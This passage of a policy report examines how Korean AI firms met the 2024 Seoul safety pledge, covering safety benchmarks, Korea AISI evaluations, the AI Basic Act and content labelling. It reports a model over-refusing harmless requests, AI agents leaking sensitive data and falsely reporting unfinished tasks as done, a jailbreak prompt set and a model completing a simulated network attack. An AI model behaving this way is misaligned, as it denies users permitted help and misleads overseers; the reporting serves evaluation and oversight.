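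K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG AI Research released on 31 July 2026, scored 99.8 on LG's test and 89.5 on Scale's. This is a large improvement, and on Scale's test the model scored higher than the three Chinese models in LG's comparison. But LG published these scores itself and could have prepared the model with Scale's test in mind.

KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) compares its Mi:dm 2.0 model with two older LG models and one from Meta. On KT's own test of harmful prompts, Mi:dm gave safe answers 92.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the larger LG model. KT also built a set of about 30,000 attack prompts using 38 known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Mi:dm gave harmful answers to 36.7% of them, the lowest share of the four models.

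KT's model came first on both of these tests, but it finished behind the larger LG model on two public Korean benchmarks, scoring 83.6% against 87.5% on the first and 81.4% against 90.0% on the second. The LG model has nearly three times as many parameters, which partly excuses KT's lower scores. KT also reasonably argued that the first benchmark wrongly penalises neutral answers, but it gave a recalculated score only for its own model.

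To its credit, KT published results that reflect badly on its own model, Mi:dm. For example, Mi:dm tended to refuse harmless requests in KT's test, while the other three models did not. KT's eleven risk categories range from self-harm to weapons but do not include loss of control, which LG lists among its future risks.

In June 2026 KT released another safety test, this time with Korea University. It has 14,135 samples for models that handle both images and text, and covers Korean issues such as rental fraud. KT used it on 12 models, including some from Google and Naver, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. The test is a better basis for comparison than a company's private test because KT worked with a university and tested a wide range of models.

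### Before and after the pledge

Much of this work began before the companies signed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Kakao announces its guidelines for responsible AI |
| January 2024 | LG AI Research publishes its first AI ethics report |
| March 2024 | KT and SK Telecom adopt their AI principles |
| April 2024 | KT founds its Responsible AI Center, and Kakao sets up a group subcommittee on technology ethics |
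| **22 May 2024** | **All four companies sign the pledge** |
| October 2024 | SK Telecom adopts its code of conduct, Kakao unveils its AI Safety Initiative and KT publishes its Responsible AI Report |
| 2025 | LG AI Research launches an AI safety task force, and SK Telecom sets up a dedicated governance team |
| September 2025 | SK Telecom launches its review portal, and KT publishes its technical report |
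| January 2026 | The AI Basic Act comes into force |

LG AI Research already had a three-step risk process when it signed the pledge, but used it only on selected projects. LG AI Research's *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress* describes the work as voluntary and commits to a report every year, so the later reports follow a plan that predates the pledge. LG began assessing all projects in five stages in 2024 but doesn't give the month, so this could have started before or after the signing.

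The best evidence that the pledge had some effect is that three of the four companies published a code, a risk system or a report in October 2024, shortly before the Korean signatories described their progress at the government conference in November. They may have wanted something to show there. But Kakao held its launch at its own developer event and based its principles on the 2023 guidelines, and SK Telecom's code put into practice principles it had adopted in March. The pledge could have sped up these projects without being the reason for them.

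In its October report, KT lists the pledge as a milestone alongside its principles and the Responsible AI Center, both of which came earlier. It does not credit the pledge with causing the report or the review process. In its technical report a year later, KT said it had developed its method by analysing the AI Basic Act and international governance trends. LG likewise cites the Act and the EU's AI Act as reasons for its impact assessment and two-track system. Legislation is therefore more likely than the pledge to have caused the later, more detailed reviews.

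## Outside testing, content labels and shared benefits

Promises about outside testing, content labels and help for other people should leave evidence that outsiders can find, whereas a company can review its own products in private. No one seems to be responsible for looking for that evidence. Korean-language web searches find no official follow-up to the pledge by the Ministry of Science and ICT other than the November 2024 conference, where the Korean signatories reported on their own actions. Another follow-up may still exist in the ministry's archives or among the papers of the Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) summits.

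Korea's AI safety institute comes closest to being an outside checker, but it tests models for general safety and does not assess whether companies have kept the pledge.

### What the institute has tested

Korea AISI opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI, a state-funded electronics research centre. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that may need national attention, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Evading oversight is a form of loss of control, the risk that Naver left out of its framework in 2026.

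In a January 2025 interview with Asia Economy, *AI Safety Research Director*, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it would build a "risk management system" with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to find hidden dangers in AI and ways to reduce them. It is unclear whether they built it. Kim also said that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential. Secrecy may make companies more willing to cooperate, but if a company ignored a warning, only it and the institute would know.

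The first published result, released on 29 December 2025, was for Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily reported that the ministry, the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body, carried out the evaluation together. This was an outside check on a signatory, but the two foreign models dated from mid-2024, so outscoring them is weak evidence of how Kanana compared with the best models of late 2025.

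In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list included the kinds of test but no scores. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that some in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to expose the gap between Korean models and those of the big foreign companies.

A month later the institute published detailed findings for the first time, in a joint report with its counterpart in Singapore. The two institutes had tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions, and found that some did. Agents that did their tasks well did not reliably protect data, and some reported that a job was finished when they had not run the tool it required. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so readers can't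 tell whether any came from a signatory.

The Kanana evaluation named the model and reflected well on it, while the Singapore report contained the more worrying findings and gave no names. Kim now says that the institute will publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses, and that it may still hide some names at a company's request. The pattern could easily continue under these terms, because companies with bad results have more reason than others to refuse publication or ask for their names to be hidden.

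### Testing before release

The ministry said in August that none of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive and inspect a model early. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, but people are already using the product by then, and a company can't take back copies of a model it has let anyone download.

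The ministry pointed out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. By its count, Britain had taken part in only two such projects, both with the United States, and Japan, Singapore and the EU in none. This is a fair defence of Korea's record on openness, but the ministry did not say whether it would introduce testing before release.

Kim's account in November 2026 does not quite match the ministry's. According to *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), he said that the institute had joined evaluations at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. The Kakao evaluation may have happened after August. More likely, Kim meant a check before an organisation starts using a system, not before a developer releases a model, since the National Assembly uses AI but does not develop it.

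The institute also carried out safety evaluations for the government's "independent AI foundation model" project, a competition to build national AI models. Naver, SK Telecom and LG AI Research all led teams. Money Today (2026) reported that Naver was eliminated in the first round and the other two reached the third. The institute has therefore probably tested models from at least some of these signatories. Because the government was choosing the winners, they had a strong reason to accept testing regardless of the pledge.

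Several foreign signatories already have their models tested before release, but outside South Korea. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Money Today. Britain's institute also received an OpenAI model before its release and tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack that would take a security expert about 20 hours.

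The pledge mentions evaluations by "home governmental entities", so an American company can keep this promise without letting the Korean institute test its models. Testing only in the home country makes sense for cyberattacks, which work much the same way everywhere. It makes less sense for conversation because, as Kim notes, the same model can give safe answers in English and less safe ones in Korean.

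Three foreign signatories have at least agreed to work with Korea. Google DeepMind signed an agreement with the ministry in April 2026. Anthropic signed one with the ministry in June, covering red teaming of AI agents and sharing information about cyber threats. OpenAI signed one directly with the institute, also in June, and plans joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language test data. All three agreements fit the pledge's promise of closer cooperation with safety institutes, though they came two years after it.

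They do not seem to have solved the access problem. In November Kim still called it a task for the future, saying that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. Even with access, the institute could not stop a release. It provides evidence, and the company and the government decide what to do with it.

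The institute is also very small. A lawmaker, Lee Jeong-heon, obtained figures from the ministry and the institute, which 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, set beside those of other countries:

| Country | Staff in September 2026 | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31, rising to 60 this year and eventually about 200 | more than 80, after a supplementary budget |
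| United Kingdom | about 200, more than 100 of them technical | about 121.6 |

The staff figures don't all count the same thing; the Korean one, for example, leaves out everyone at the institute who doesn't test models. But Britain spends almost 14 times as much as Korea. The Korean institute has five servers for running AI models, two of them rented, and Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test the largest models properly. The list of 42 models works out at more than two and a half a month, which probably left little time for long investigations.

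Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. This would help, but an independent institute would still need companies to hand over their models.

In the meantime, companies still do much of the testing themselves. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) reports that Naver and Kakao now combine their own assessments with outside checks. In August 2026 Kakao announced that two small models in its Kanana-2 series had come first in a safety comparison with foreign models of similar size. Kakao ran the comparison on its own platform but used a Korean benchmark that TTA had helped to develop, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Kakao had also released both models openly, so researchers can run their own safety tests without asking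 permission, which makes the claim easier to challenge than one about a model that only Kakao can run.

The institute may soon be more useful for the promise to monitor and respond to incidents. On 12 November 2026, it and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned. It hopes to open a website for reports from the general public in early 2027. If the institute keeps and publishes dated records, outsiders could at last compare when a company learned of a problem with when it acted.

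### Labels on AI content

Several signatories were labelling AI-generated images before they signed the pledge. Adobe has attached "Content Credentials", a signed record of how a file was made, to images from its Firefly generator since 2023. In August 2023, Google introduced SynthID, a hidden mark in the image itself. Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones, released in January 2024, put a visible mark on pictures that users altered with the phones' generative tools. In February 2024, OpenAI began adding a record of origin to images from DALL-E 3, using C2PA, the industry standard that Adobe helped to create.

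These four companies therefore had something to show on the day they signed, and the pledge can take no credit for it.

Each approach has weaknesses. A record of origin is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the data on upload. People can crop out a visible mark. A hidden mark survives more kinds of editing, but a reader needs the right detector to find it, and a detector for Google's mark will not recognise other kinds. A more basic problem for the pledge's wider aim of limiting disinformation is that people who want to deceive can remove the label or use a tool that never adds one.

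### What the AI Basic Act requires

According to the OECD, the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The Act made part of the labelling promise mandatory for companies that offer AI services in South Korea, whether or not they signed the pledge.

Article 31 requires a company to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, and to label its output as AI-generated. If the output is audio, an image or video that people could mistake for reality, the company must make the notice easy for them to recognise. For artistic works, it may give the notice in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The promise Naver and Kakao made in 2024 was vague, but they have to follow these rules in their own generative services.

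Article 32 also requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. These duties are close to the pledge's promise on internal risk policies, with a report to the government added. But they apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold set by the government. This is probably far more than any Korean signatory has used, so the rule mainly concerns the leading American developers. For this promise, most of the Korean companies' models are still covered only by the pledge.

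The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly the price of a family car. The ministry can impose it directly on a company that fails to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. If a company leaves the label off an image, the ministry must first order it to correct the fault and can fine it only if it disobeys. Large companies will probably care more about a public order than about the fine.

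The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, starting when the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of the activity around the Act in 2026 was educational. Herald Business reported, for example, that the Seoul district of Seocho held a forum in June to help local AI companies understand the law, including its labelling standards.

### New models, courses and training

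The promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models is the easiest of the innovation promises to check. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, initially counted five "notable" South Korean models released in 2025. Digital Today reported that the count was set to rise to eight after the ministry complained of omissions. Four of the eight came from LG AI Research, one from SK Telecom and one from Naver's cloud business.

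These three signatories kept investing, but five of the eight models came from the government's foundation-model project, which gave companies a much more direct incentive than the pledge did. A count of models also leaves out companies such as Samsung that may spend heavily on AI without producing a model that Stanford considers notable.

LG's open models are a better case because other people can use them. In August 2024, less than three months after signing, LG AI Research released a version of its EXAONE 3.0 model for anyone to download. This was useful to universities and research labs, which the pledge promises to support. The licence allowed research but not commercial use, so a startup could experiment with the model but needed a separate agreement to build a product on it. The release is therefore good evidence that LG kept its promise to researchers, but only weak evidence that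 it kept its promise to small firms.

LG's training schemes show how little a company had to change to meet the pledge. Its LG Aimers programme, which fits the promise on training, has taught AI to young people since 2022. In February 2024 LG AI Research, Microsoft and Salesforce were among eight organisations that signed an agreement on ethical AI with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. LG has since worked with UNESCO on an online course in AI ethics that is open to people in many countries. The course is a fairly good fit for the promise to join international efforts to build AI skills, but the partnership behind it predates the pledge.

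Whether such a course narrows the gap between rich and poor countries depends on who takes it. A useful report would include how many people finished the course, where they live and whether they could follow it in their own language, but the pledge doesn't commit signatories to reporting any of this.

### The ethics principles of August 2026

Although South Korea now had a law, the government added another voluntary text, its national AI ethics principles, on 24 August 2026. The text is based on three values: human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Its seven principles are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. They are addressed to users, public agencies and civil society as well as companies, and are meant to support more specific standards without replacing existing laws, according to Lee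 (2026), in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*.

Under the guidance, developers should define an AI system's role, allow people to intervene when necessary and guard against excessive reliance on it. When AI affects someone's rights or opportunities, that person should receive information about its limits and the criteria behind its decisions. For example, a bank that used AI to turn down loans would have to give applicants this information to follow the principles, and a label on its website would not be enough.

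But it would face no penalty under the principles if it didn't. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, called them a declaration of what the government considers important. Choi did not want them to become too prescriptive, because ethical problems differ so much between services, and argued that industries and companies should write more concrete codes of their own. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes an industry official who said these were things "we obviously need to do anyway". The remark applies equally well to much of the pledge.

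The government's answer is to develop guidance based on real cases and checklists for each sector. This would address the complaint that the principles are vague, but it would do less about enforcement because companies would fill in the checklists themselves. Kakao and SK Telecom already have such checklists, and getting someone outside the company to check the answers is harder.
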